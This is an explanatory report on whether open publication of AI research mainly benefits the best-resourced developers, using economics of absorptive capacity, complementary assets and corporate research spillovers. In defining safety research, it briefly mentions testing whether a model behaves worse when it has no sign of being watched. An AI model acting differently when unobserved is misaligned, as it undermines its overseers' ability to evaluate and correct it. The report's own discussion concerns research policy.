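# Who Benefits When AI Safety and Capabilities Research Is Published Openly

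## The question and the terms it needs

Open publication of AI research means releasing papers, program code, datasets and trained models for anyone to use without paying. In the 2010s, even large companies often did this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presenting their latest work at conferences and posting it online, sometimes with the code. Several companies have since become more guarded. The policy institute Chatham House points to OpenAI, which launched with openness as part of its brand but by February 2023 wrote that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness". Mistral, a French company that started as an open-source lab in mid-2023, did not release its Mistral Large model openly in early 2024. But OpenAI released a model for anyone to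 download in August 2025.

A paper that anyone can read may still help some readers far more than others. Suppose a university group publishes a training method that halves the computing power a model needs to reach a given standard. A doctoral student with $1,000 for rented chips can now run what used to be $2,000 worth of experiments. A company planning to spend $500 million on one training run can save $250 million, or spend the whole sum and get a better model. But the company may already have had the same method in-house for a year, in which case it gained nothing from the paper, while the student gained a great deal. The company's larger potential saving therefore doesn't by itself show that open research subsidizes the companies that need it least, or that researchers who care about who leads in AI should think twice before publishing.

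### What there is to publish

Bostrom describes openness as a vector, meaning a list of separate settings, each of which a developer can turn up or down. The settings include scientific findings, source code, data, safety techniques, the developer's goals and governance, and the capabilities its systems have reached. He notes that even the most open company of 2017 could have gone further by putting always-on webcams in the lab or hiring out its staff as consultants to other groups.

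Others divide the list differently. The AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, separates technical information (papers, data, code) from strategic information (goals, forecasts, who sits on the ethics board). Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, count eight components, including the computing hardware and the people who do the work. Those two additions matter here because a company can give away a trained model and keep the machines and staff that made it. Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, likewise complain that talk of "open" AI often overlooks the concentration of the industry that builds large systems.

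The settings can differ widely in practice. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. The public therefore knows about the finding but lacks the methods to reproduce it. This is enough for a bank deciding whether to replace its encryption, but not much use to a rival research team.

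Krakovna points out that a neural network result can be hard to reproduce from a paper published without its code, because the hyperparameters (settings people choose before training, such as the size of each learning step) need a lot of tuning and computer systems differ. A developer can also describe a model without releasing it. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake reviews and news.

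Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined that episode in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* and argued that each layer of a release helps different people. A strong scientific insight most helps highly skilled readers who could not quite have reached it themselves. Code is more useful to less skilled readers, since experts can rebuild it from the paper. The trained model most helps people who can't afford to train one. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about misuse, but the same reasoning applies to a company assessing what its competitors will gain from a release.

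Bostrom thought sharing safety techniques was "unambiguously good" so long as it did not give away too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about goals. He had mixed views on openness about capabilities, and his main worry about sharing science and code was that it could make the race between developers closer.

### Terms

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. An algorithm is non-rival because a million people can run it at once, but a chip is rival because nobody else can use it while one team is training a model on it. Much of the dispute about open research arises because the published part is non-rival, while much of what readers need in order to use it is rival.

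A *knowledge spillover* is the use of one party's research by others who did not pay for it. For example, in 2019 two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version, partly to show that holding the model back was futile. *Absorptive capacity* is an organisation's ability to recognise, assimilate and apply knowledge produced elsewhere. *Complementary assets* are whatever else a firm needs to profit from an idea. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore. The company earns something from the invention even if every competitor copies it, because it owns ore of that kind. In AI, the complementary assets are computing power, data, skilled staff and customers.

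*Compute* is the computing power used to train, test or run models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) observe in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training an advanced model requires a large investment in compute, although the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls over time. A model's *weights* are the numbers, adjusted during training, that store what the model has learned. The files that OpenAI withheld in 2019 were weights. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

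This report discusses three kinds of research. *Capabilities research* aims to make AI systems more able or cheaper to build, like the imaginary training method above. *Safety research* aims to make systems behave as intended or to detect when they don't, for example by testing whether a model behaves worse when it has no sign that anyone is watching. *Interpretability* covers methods for working out what goes on inside a trained model. For instance, a researcher might train a small classifier on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is about to give a false answer. These labels describe what the work is for, but people may use it for other purposes. A tool that locates the cause of a model's errors can help both someone worried about deception and someone who just wants a better product.

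### Three senses of benefit

The claim that open research "mainly benefits" the biggest developers can refer to at least three kinds of gain. A party's absolute gain is how much better off the publication makes it. Its relative gain is how much its position improves compared with its rivals'. The public gain is how much society as a whole benefits, including people who never hear of the paper.

The economics of research and development (R&D) gives good reason to keep these apart. In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) studied 1,985 US firms with data up to 2015 and tried to separate two effects of one firm's R&D on others. Firms working on similar technology can learn from it and become more productive, while firms selling similar products can lose customers to it. They measured technological closeness by the kinds of patents firms held, and market closeness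 by the industries they sold in. A firm's market value rose with the R&D of its technological neighbours and fell with the R&D of its product rivals. They estimated that an extra dollar of R&D returned 13.6% to the firm that spent it and 57.7% to society.

These figures show that private and public returns can be very different, but they don't measure the value of publishing an AI paper, because they cover all R&D by patenting firms across the economy, and knowledge also spreads through patents and departing staff. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013), an earlier paper in the same line of work, found that smaller firms' R&D brings lower returns to society because those firms work more in technological niches. That result concerns who generates spillovers, whereas the question here is who benefits from them.

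A recent release by OpenAI shows how one publication can score differently on each count. In November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which includes the company's internal record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The record covers 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code.

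Competitors probably gained little in absolute terms, since a curve of scores doesn't show how to improve them, though knowing how fast progress can go is worth something. OpenAI still gave up some advantage relative to them. Pachocki wrote that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. This must have undone part of OpenAI's disadvantage.

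The public's gain looks larger than either company's. The evaluation organisation METR analysed the data within two days. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Outsiders could not have worked that out without the release. How much the public gains depends on whether anyone acts on the finding, for example by adopting Pachocki's proposal that developers hold to common limits until their ability to monitor their models catches up.

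A published training method could have nearly the opposite effect, giving every developer a large absolute gain but no relative gain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the extreme case mathematically, with N companies that share all their findings fully and immediately. Research by any one company then helps all of them reach the goal sooner, and each has the same 1/N chance of winning no matter how much it contributes. Whether the public gains depends on whether it is good for AI to arrive sooner.

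That model assumes that all the companies can use a shared finding equally well. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) drops the assumption for the case of a newcomer competing with an established developer. When the established developer opens up its model, the cost of adapting the newcomer's model to a given quality falls by a factor of

1 + γη,

where η is how much the established developer disclosed and γ is how well the disclosed material fits the newcomer's model. With η at 1 and a good fit (γ = 1), the cost halves. With a poor fit (γ = 0.25), the same disclosure cuts it by only a fifth.

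### The argument under test

The suspicion that open research mainly helps the strongest developers can now take the form of an argument.

1. Using published research takes absorptive capacity and complementary assets.
2. A few firms hold most of these.
3. So those firms gain most from open research.
4. The same holds for safety findings and interpretability tools.
5. So decisions about what to publish, and how, should take account of who will use it.

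Premise 1 is about readers, so the relevant evidence compares what different organisations do with the same public knowledge. The premise would be doubtful if groups with few staff and little compute regularly got as much out of published work as large companies do. The Brown students are a small piece of evidence against it.

Supporting premise 2 requires counts of who holds the chips, data, staff and customers. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues (2023) state flatly in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that few organisations have the resources to work at the cutting edge. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) provide older, more indirect evidence in *The De-democratization of AI*. They examined publication at the top academic venues and concluded that firms were crowding out some universities. However, Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that models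 with openly released weights trail the best models by about three months on average. If the gap is that small, either the leading firms have less control over the necessary assets than premise 2 implies, or their control matters less. But Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek, which have all released such models, are not short of resources.

The step to premise 3 is probably the weakest. Even if premises 1 and 2 are true, the firms best able to use a finding are often the most likely to have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication does most for actors in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it independently. On that view, the leading developer may gain less from a typical paper than the company in fifth place. They make an exception for insights that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had. Even the most capable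 readers benefit from these, because they would not have found them either. Premise 3 is therefore more plausible for deep and surprising results than for incremental ones. Testing it requires evidence about who adopted a published method and whether they would have had it anyway.

It also matters whether "benefit" in premise 3 means an absolute gain or a gain relative to other developers. Pilz and colleagues argue that the largest investors in compute may keep their lead by pioneering new capabilities, even as existing ones spread to everyone else. Smaller developers would then gain in absolute terms but never catch up.

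Testing Premise 4 requires evidence on who adopts safety methods and interpretability tools, and on whether they use them to lower risk or to improve products. If the premise is true, that might be good news. If frontier developers train the most dangerous systems, a safety technique that only they can apply has reached the people who most need it, and publishing it may benefit the public a great deal even though it strengthens the leading companies.

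Premise 5 is a recommendation, so measurement alone cannot establish it. It needs a view about whom one wants to help and evidence that the form of a release changes who benefits, as Shevlane and Dafoe's distinction between insight, code and weights implies. They also warn against the common excuse that one more paper makes no difference because someone else would soon have published the same thing. A researcher can nearly always say this, so they advise asking what decision one would want the whole field to make.

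## Absorptive capacity, or why free knowledge is not equally usable

Economists long assumed that any firm could absorb public knowledge at no cost. In *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, Leahy and Neary (2007) trace this view to papers by Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962). If it were true, reading would take no absorptive capacity, and a start-up and a large company would learn the same amount from the same paper, so half of premise 1 would be false.

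The best-known reply comes from Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal. In *Innovation and Learning* (1989), they argued that a firm's research spending produces new findings and also builds the firm's ability to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they explained where that ability comes from and why firms can lose it.

### Learning takes prior knowledge

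Their explanation starts with individuals, who learn new material more easily when it connects to something they already know. They cite a 1984 comparison in which students who already knew Pascal learned LISP, another programming language, much more effectively than students who had never programmed. Similarly, when a paper on training AI models combines five changes to get an improvement, someone who has trained dozens of models can often guess which change produced it, while a beginner has to copy all five without knowing which ones matter.

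An organisation's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' knowledge. A company may rely on one well-read person to follow the outside literature, but that person achieves little if nobody else knows enough to understand their reports. A team whose members all know the same things has the opposite problem. They talk to each other easily but may stop taking in outside ideas, a habit known as "not invented here".

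A firm that lacks absorptive capacity could try to gain it by hiring. Cohen and Levinthal thought this would work only partly, because outside knowledge has to fit the firm's own products, problems and routines, which newcomers learn on the job. They cite 1982 research that found long delays before new technical staff became fully useful. AI researchers may settle in faster, since many companies use similar tools and train similar models, but this is a guess.

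### The 1989 model

Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates the 1989 model and defines each of its terms. With the research of all the firm's rivals added together as R, it reads

z = M + γ(θR + T).

Here z is the knowledge a firm gains in a given period, and M is its own research. θ is the share of rivals' research that leaks out, from 0 (perfect secrecy) to 1 (everything becomes public). T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university science. γ is the firm's absorptive capacity, the fraction of rivals' leaked research and of T that it can take in and use. γ rises with the firm's own research, though each extra unit adds less than the one before.

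When a company publishes a method, a larger share of its industry's research becomes available to other firms (θ rises). When a university publishes one, the stock of knowledge from outside the industry (T) grows. Neither helps a firm with no absorptive capacity (γ = 0), because it learns only from its own work.

How much research a firm needs to reach a given γ depends on how hard the learning is. Cohen and Levinthal expected learning to be harder when the knowledge is complex, when each finding builds on earlier ones, when the field moves fast, when people haven't written down what they know, and when the knowledge wasn't produced with the firm's needs in mind. A supplier's manual, for example, is easier to use than a physics paper. AI research is harder to learn because it moves very fast and builds heavily on itself, but a lot of it comes with code, which makes it easier.

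### An invented example

Suppose two firms face the same pool of outside knowledge, worth 100 units. The large firm does 10 units of its own research and has a γ of 0.8, so it ends up with 10 + 0.8 × 100 = 90 units. The small firm does 1 unit of research and has a γ of 0.1, so it ends up with 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11 units.

Without the pool, the large firm would have had 10 units of knowledge and the small firm 1. With it, they have 90 and 11. The large firm gained eight times as many units, but the small firm multiplied its knowledge by 11 and the large firm by only 9. The large firm therefore "benefits most" in units but not in percentages. Relative gain is also ambiguous, because the gap between the firms grew from 9 units to 79 while the ratio fell from 10 to about 8.

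The ratio would also fall with other numbers, because extra research has diminishing returns for γ. Ten times the research therefore produces less than ten times the absorptive capacity (eight times in this case). The ratio would have risen only if the small firm's γ were below 0.08, which could happen if firms had to do some minimum amount of research before they could absorb much.

Which measure to use depends on how a firm's earnings rise with its knowledge. The 1989 model assumes that they rise at a diminishing rate, but many curves fit that description. If earnings go up by the same amount each time knowledge doubles, the small firm earns slightly more from the pool than the large one. If earnings rise with the square root of knowledge, the large firm earns nearly three times as much from it. And if all customers buy the best product, the small firm sells nothing with or without the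 pool.

The example also favours the large firm by treating the whole pool as new to it. If the firm had already worked out half of the pool's contents, it would gain 40 units instead of 80. This kind of overlap, which the model leaves out, is the reason for Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

### Lockout

Absorptive capacity builds on itself, because what a firm learns this year makes next year's papers easier to read. Cohen and Levinthal concluded that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again be able to use new findings there, however valuable they become. They called this "lockout" and gave two reasons for it. First, the firm no longer understands the early signs that the field has become promising, so it sees no reason to return. Second, even if it does notice, catching up costs more than keeping up would have.

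This can happen even when firms act sensibly, because a firm needs some absorptive capacity to judge what more of it would be worth. Cohen and Levinthal mention the calculator industry, where a number of firms left the market when electronics replaced electromechanical parts. If the small firm in the invented example drops its one unit of research and its γ falls to zero, doubling the pool to 200 units takes the large firm from 90 to 170 and leaves the small firm with nothing.

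However, firms and countries that are far behind also have more to copy. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, set out a simple model of this for countries. The growth a country gets from imitation is

μ(1/a − 1),

where a is its productivity as a share of the world's best and μ is how intensively it imitates. At half the best level, this equals μ. At a tenth, it equals 9μ, so a very backward country should catch up quickly. But μ may itself shrink as the distance grows, because copying more distant technology takes more skilled people. If it shrinks fast enough, the country falls further behind. Aghion and Jaravel conclude that countries with little absorptive capacity may never catch up unless governments rebuild it, for example through education and research.

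The same two forces apply to AI developers, although a company, unlike a country, can start with a staff of experts. Mistral had its own large model within a year of starting, presumably because its founders already knew the field. Lockout is a bigger threat to an organisation that has never employed experts than to a new one that starts with them.

### Why spillovers can raise research spending

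Spillovers can make firms do less research because rivals share the results. That is the traditional view, but Cohen and Levinthal showed that spillovers can also make firms do more, because a firm gets more from its own research when others publish more. Suppose a second unit of research would raise the small firm's γ from 0.1 to 0.19. With an outside pool of 100, that unit brings the firm 10 units of knowledge, the 1 it produces and 9 more that it can now absorb. With a pool of 10, it brings 1.9.

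Firms still have a reason to hold back on research, since some of their findings will help their competitors. Whether this outweighs the benefit of being better able to use others' research depends partly on how much a firm loses when a rival improves, and also on how hard the learning is. When learning is difficult, a firm needs to do its own research to use what others publish, and its rivals have more trouble using what it leaks.

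To test these ideas, Cohen and Levinthal combined spending data from 1975 to 1977 with a survey of US research managers. Their sample covered 1,719 business units in 318 firms. As they had predicted, research spending rose more with the relevance of basic science to an industry than with the relevance of applied science, which firms can use with less work. The exception was computer science, which they had classed as applied but which had an effect similar to that of some of the basic sciences. They suggested that the field's rapid pace made it harder to absorb.

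Cohen and Levinthal could examine four industries separately. In two of them, chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research where more of it leaked out. This is suggestive, but they acknowledged that it wasn't a direct test of their model. They had to infer how hard learning was from which sciences the managers rated as relevant.

If Cohen and Levinthal are right, open research isn't free to use. A company that wants the benefit has to pay for a research department first, even if competitors can read everything that department publishes. Cohen and Levinthal used this idea to explain why some firms fund basic science, which prepares them to be a "fast second" when somebody else makes the breakthrough.

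### Complementary assets are something else

A firm can understand an invention perfectly and still make no money from it. The British company EMI developed the CAT scanner, which uses X-rays to make cross-sectional images of the body, and introduced it in the United States in 1973. EMI lost its market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his influential 1986 paper, the economist David Teece uses the case to examine who profits from new technology.

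His answer depends first on appropriability, which is tight for the formula of Coca-Cola syrup, because competitors can't easily obtain it, and loose for the simplex algorithm, a mathematical planning method that anyone can use. When appropriability is loose, rivals copy the idea, and the profits go to whoever controls the other things needed to sell it, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service.

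Teece adds that these complementary assets matter more when they are hard to get. Generic ones, like the equipment for making running shoes, are available to almost anyone. Specialised ones depend on the innovation, or the innovation depends on them. He calls assets cospecialised when they and the innovation depend on each other, as with the repair shops Mazda needed for its rotary engine.

In terms of the 1989 model, absorptive capacity determines how much a firm learns, and complementary assets determine how much it earns from that knowledge. The usual definition of absorptive capacity makes this distinction less clear because it includes the ability to apply knowledge commercially. A practical way to tell the two apart is to imagine giving an organisation what it seems to lack.

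A team of five excellent researchers with almost no compute can read a new paper on training methods, see that one of its claims is doubtful and work out how to improve the rest. The team already has absorptive capacity but lacks a complementary asset. With a large cluster of chips on loan for a month, it could train a model.

A rich retailer may own the chips and have millions of customers, but if it employs nobody who has ever trained a model, the paper won't help it. The code may help it start a training run, but if the run fails on the third day, no one there will know why. The retailer can hire experts, but it will struggle to tell good ones from bad ones, and they will need time to learn its business.

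Money can therefore solve the team's problem quickly, at least up to the scale of compute that it can rent. The retailer's problem takes longer to solve. But the retailer can easily avoid it by buying a finished AI product from someone else, an option the model doesn't include. It then benefits from the published research without absorbing any of it.

One kind of shortage can also lead to the other, because researchers build absorptive capacity by doing research, and AI research takes compute. If the five researchers go years without a cluster, they may lose their sense of how large models behave. They could slow this loss by staying in close contact with people who still have one. *Basic Research, Applied Research and Innovation in the Semiconductor and Pharmaceutical Industries* (Lim, 2000) includes ties to the outside scientific community among the ways a firm can build absorptive capacity.

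Unlike absorptive capacity, which is a property of the learner, tacit knowledge (know-how that people haven't put into words) is a property of what there is to learn. Teece notes that such knowledge is hard to pass on unless someone who has it can demonstrate it. It therefore lowers γ for everyone who has only the paper, including experts.

Absorptive capacity is also different from size, since the team of five has plenty of it in this field and the enormous retailer has almost none.

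### Teece's argument applied to generative AI

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, used Teece's ideas in 2024 to predict how competition in generative AI would develop. They expected a few firms to dominate the building of large general-purpose models, with newcomers mostly confined to making applications on top. They didn't think patents or secrecy would keep competitors out for long. They expected control of complementary assets to do it, and listed six:

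- the chips, software and networks for training models
- the capacity to run models for large numbers of users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks for measuring performance
- large amounts of training data that are not public
- feedback from users, which improves the model and so attracts more users

A company can hold on to some of these assets much more firmly than others. A cluster of chips is hard for a rival to acquire. A benchmark is usually little use unless other people adopt it, so its owner has good reason to share it. Safety procedures fall in between, because a company can publish its methods but can't so easily hand over its staff or its reputation with regulators.

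Azoulay and colleagues dismiss debates about what counts as "open" AI. They think the openness of a technology has historically been only weakly related to how much competition there is. For example, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market for synthetic insulin more than two decades after patents on its formulation expired, because they have brands and distribution.

Tacit knowledge may also play a role. The science behind large models is in textbooks, but training one also takes craft, such as knowing which settings to try and what to do when there are problems with the data. Companies can write some of this down if they choose to. In 2022, Meta released the logbooks its engineers kept while training a model called OPT, which gave outsiders a rare view of the work.

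The best evidence in the paper by Azoulay and colleagues comes from the leak of Meta's language model Llama. Meta offered selected researchers access to it in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted its weights online for anyone to download. University groups quickly built new models on it, including Alpaca at Stanford. By the end of 2023, according to the paper's count, 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups introduced were based on Llama or its direct descendants.

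So many people outside the largest companies had the absorptive capacity to use a strong model once they had the weights, but they had lacked the means to train one. Even after the leak, customers flocked to the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That fits Teece's theory, but a simpler explanation is that people may just have preferred the better product. In comparisons that Azoulay and colleagues cite, the best closed models clearly outperformed the open ones.

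They also note an exception to their forecast in protein structure prediction, where an academic group produced a model called RoseTTAFold soon after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. Expertise counts for more where the complementary assets are easy to get, as they were here. Most of the training data were public, the compute was within a university's reach, and the users were scientists who didn't need a polished product.

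The six assets may matter more for profit than for capability. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models suggests that rivals can follow the leaders closely, but it doesn't measure how many of them can do so profitably.

### When learning is easy

The obvious objection is that AI research may be unusually easy to absorb. Papers are free, many come with working code, and an AI assistant can explain the difficult parts or adapt the code to a new machine. Cohen and Levinthal accepted that if a firm could use outside knowledge without any special expertise, its own research would add nothing to its absorptive capacity. They also expected innovations built into machines to spread faster than those that require expertise from their users, and downloadable code and weights are close to the first kind.

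In the invented example, effortless learning would give both firms a γ of 1. They would end up with 110 and 101 units of knowledge, so the large firm's advantage would almost disappear in percentage terms. But the small firm would not necessarily earn as much. This is Teece's case of loose appropriability, in which everyone has the idea and profits depend on who owns the assets. The objection therefore weakens one half of premise 1 and makes the other half more important.

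Learning will probably still take some effort, though. Running someone's code is easier than improving it, and somebody still has to decide which of thousands of papers deserves a week of work. Dreyfus extends the 1989 model to include the cost of searching for outside knowledge, and finds that search and a firm's own research make each other more valuable. AI assistants could also make searching easier, but a team with no experience would have trouble telling when the assistant had picked the wrong paper.

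Making learning easier might not help the weaker firm at first. In the 1989 model, a firm's own research improves its ability to absorb knowledge more when learning is harder. Leahy and Neary object that this can't be true at the extreme, because no amount of research helps when absorption is impossible. In their version, a firm's own research improves absorption only when learning is neither effortless nor impossible.

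The invented firms show the same pattern. The gap between them is 9 whether neither can absorb anything (10 and 1) or both absorb everything (110 and 101). It was 79 when the large firm could use most of the pool and the small firm could use little of it. An AI assistant that made a nearly unreadable field just difficult could therefore widen the gap between expert and inexperienced teams, and a much better assistant could close it again.

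## Evidence from corporate science on who gains from published research

A US patent has to list the earlier work that the invention draws on, often including scientific papers. Economists use these lists to trace which companies used published research. If a chipmaker's patent cites another chipmaker's paper, that research probably helped the company that holds the patent.

Studies of corporate science are the best available test of premise 3, that the best-resourced firms gain most from open research. They cover thousands of firms over several decades, though mostly in manufacturing rather than AI.

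### What a company loses when rivals use its papers

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, studied why companies publish science that competitors can read. They matched 800,000 papers by US companies from 1980 to 2015 with the patents that cite them.

In their model, two firms sell competing products, but only one does research. That firm first decides how much research to do, then both firms decide how much to innovate, and finally they compete for customers. Research lowers the first firm's cost of innovating, and also the rival's to the extent that the rival can learn from it. The first firm should therefore keep adding research until another dollar of it would save less on innovation than that dollar plus the profit lost to a stronger rival.

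Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would save the firm $15 million on its next product. If the rival could use the results to take $7 million of the firm's profit, the project would lose $2 million. If the rival could take only $3.5 million, the project would make $1.5 million.

In the model, the firm is worth less when its rival gets better at learning from its research. The effect on how much research the firm does is less certain, because the firm might respond to a stronger rival by innovating more, which would make its own research more useful.

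Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020, working-paper version) studied 3,807 listed US manufacturers. They counted how often each company's patents cited its own papers and how often other companies' patents did, giving more weight to citations from companies that sold similar products. Companies published more when their own patents had made more use of their science, and less when rivals' patents had. Investors also valued a company's science more highly if the company used it, and less highly if rivals did.

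A promising field attracts both research and patents, so simple comparisons could mislead. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer therefore also used state tax credits for R&D, which affect how much rivals patent without making the science more promising. On those estimates, a company needed about 0.63 citations from its own patents to offset the value it lost from one citation by a rival. The researchers did not claim to have proved cause and effect.

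Rivals' use of a company's published research has grown faster than the company's own use of it. According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), companies cited their own science and rivals' science equally often in 1990, but by 2015 they cited rivals' science twice as often as their own.

The working paper estimates that these changes could account for up to 40% of the fall in corporate publishing since 1980, which looks too high. It finds that a 1% rise in rival citations went with a 0.146% drop in papers. It multiplies this by a 350% rise in rival citations to get 51%, then subtracts 12 percentage points for the growth in companies' use of their own science. But the paper's equation is in logarithms, so the effects compound. A 350% rise multiplies rival citations by 4.5, and 4.5 to the power of −0.146 is about 0.80, a drop of 20%. Allowing for companies'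 own use in the same way reduces the drop to about 13%. Publishing fell by about 60% relative to sales, so most of the decline must have other causes.

Three details in the working paper say more about who gains.

- Much of the outside use does the publisher little harm. Companies with at least one cited paper received an average of 8.6 outside citations a year, but only 3.1 after weighting for how closely the two companies competed.
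- Companies and outsiders tend to find the same papers useful. Papers that a company's own patents cited received 1.1 outside citations on average, compared with 0.1 for its other papers. A company would therefore struggle to publish only the work that is useless to others while keeping the valuable work to itself.
- Other things being equal, a company was worth more when its product rivals had published more papers, and less when they had more patents.

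The last result is the most direct evidence that readers benefit. It also helps explain why other firms both learn from a company's R&D and lose customers to it ("business stealing"). Bloom and colleagues found that the value of the learning outweighed the lost business, making the return to society at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the R&D. An earlier version of their paper also found spillovers in three high-tech sectors. Lucking and colleagues later estimated that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from three to four. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer's figures suggest that the knowledge comes mainly from papers and the business stealing mainly from patented products.

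This evidence doesn't show that the biggest companies gain most. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer studied the cost to the company that publishes research. They counted only patents held by listed US companies, so their figures leave out any private start-up or foreign company that built on the same papers.

### What comes back to the publisher

In the two-firm model the rival never does research, so it can't discover anything that would help the firm it learned from. But readers sometimes improve on what they read. In 1986 two IBM researchers, Müller and Bednorz, found a material that superconducts (conducts electricity without resistance) at unusually high temperatures. Within weeks of the announcement, groups at the University of Houston, the University of Alabama and Bell Labs had made important further discoveries.

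Shvadron (2025), in *Bread Upon the Waters*, counted 16 IBM patents that cite the original paper and another 563 that cite research building on it. He estimated that the first group was worth $146 million to IBM and the second $1.9 billion. Only part of the second figure can be a reward for publishing, because Shvadron followed citations for up to three steps. By that point several hundred thousand articles descended from the paper, and IBM's patents would probably have cited some of them anyway.

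He then repeated the count for all the corporate papers he could trace. The table gives the results for the 224,881 papers from 1980 to 2000, which had the most time to attract citations.

| Shortest link from a company's patent to its own paper | Share of papers | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| The patent cites the paper | 7.0% | 3.5 years |
| The patent cites outside research that cites the paper | 7.3% | 8.2 years |
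| The link runs through two outside papers | 12.3% | 11.2 years |
| The link runs through three outside papers | 13.6% | 13.4 years |
| No link found | 59.8% | |

Companies patented something directly based on only 7% of their papers, but another 33% were indirectly linked to a patent. Including papers up to 2015 lowers these shares to 5.7% and 22.4%.

These links don't show that outside research helped the company, because good papers attract followers and also lead to good patents. Shvadron therefore looked for papers that got extra attention by luck. Journal staff usually group accepted papers into issues by date, so a company's paper may happen to share an issue with work by a famous scientist. When people still browsed printed journals in libraries, more of them picked up the issue with the famous name in it, and some then noticed the company's paper.

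Shvadron measured fame by the H-index, which is 20 for someone with 20 papers that have at least 20 citations each. For every corporate paper, he added the two highest H-indexes among the other authors in the same issue, and he compared papers only with others from the same journal and year. The method passed some sensible checks. Famous authors in a randomly chosen issue made no difference, and the effect was stronger before reading moved online.

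When a paper by luck drew twice as much follow-on research, its authors at the company were more likely to publish again (about 59%, up from 50%) and to file a patent five or more years later (about 37%, up from 30%). They were also more likely to be publishing at the same company ten years later, even though publishing is thought to help competitors poach staff.

The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. A simple comparison without the journal-issue method gives an effect on later publishing only about a fifteenth as large. Shvadron suggests the gap may arise because readers who came across a paper by chance worked in distant fields and found unusual uses for it. That is possible, but the gap is wide enough to leave the size of the effect in doubt.

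Outside research can help a company by giving it ideas or by showing its managers which of their teams are doing good work. Shvadron found signs of both, since follow-on research led to more patents that cited it and more that didn't. He quotes a former Google Brain employee who claimed that Google for some time linked its criteria for promoting researchers to outside recognition of their work.

Some companies benefited more from the follow-on research than others. The effect on later patents was larger when the company had also patented the work in the paper. For example, if a university lab finds a cheaper way to make a patented material, the patent's owner can use the improvement, while competitors still need permission to make the material. The effect was smaller when the company had written the paper with academics. Shvadron suggests that the company had left part of the research to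 others and so was less able to build on what followed. This fits the idea of absorptive capacity.

Following Teece, Shvadron treats the patents as complementary assets, although they also affect how much of the profit from an innovation a firm can capture. Computing power might have a similar effect for an AI developer, but he didn't test that.

Jee and Sohn (2023), in *A firm's creation of proprietary knowledge linked to the knowledge spilled over*, looked for a similar pattern in AI papers that companies published between 2006 and 2017. They tracked the growing pool of later papers that cited each one and used Cox regression, which estimates what changes the rate at which an event happens, to study when related patents appeared. As the pool grew, both the original company and outsiders patented more, but the link was significantly stronger for the original company. The same was true when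 the later papers stayed close to the original idea. When more of the pool came from industry, the company and outsiders benefited to a similar degree.

Jee and Sohn point out that the companies publishing AI research had large datasets, which they needed both to do the research and to profit from it. This fits the view that companies with the right assets gain most from publishing. However, a good idea would attract citations and patents even if the later papers helped nobody. Jee and Sohn also group all outsiders together, so their comparison doesn't show whether large rivals gained more than small ones.

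In another study of AI, cited by Shvadron, Shen (2022) compared corporate AI patents that had a matching scientific paper with patents that had none. The papers appear to have brought the inventions to a broader audience of outside inventors.

### What established companies take from universities

Industry wrote only about 8% of US science and engineering articles in 2010, so premise 3 depends heavily on how companies use articles written by others. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between the papers, patented inventions and people with PhDs that universities produce. It estimates how much of each was relevant to a given company, for example by comparing the text of PhD dissertations with that of the company's patents.

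A technical breakthrough can increase both university and corporate research, so the study uses changes in university research that had political causes. The political make-up of congressional subcommittees affects the budgets of the federal agencies that fund science, and companies differ in how much their fields depend on each agency. A change in one agency's budget therefore affects research in some companies' fields more than in others.

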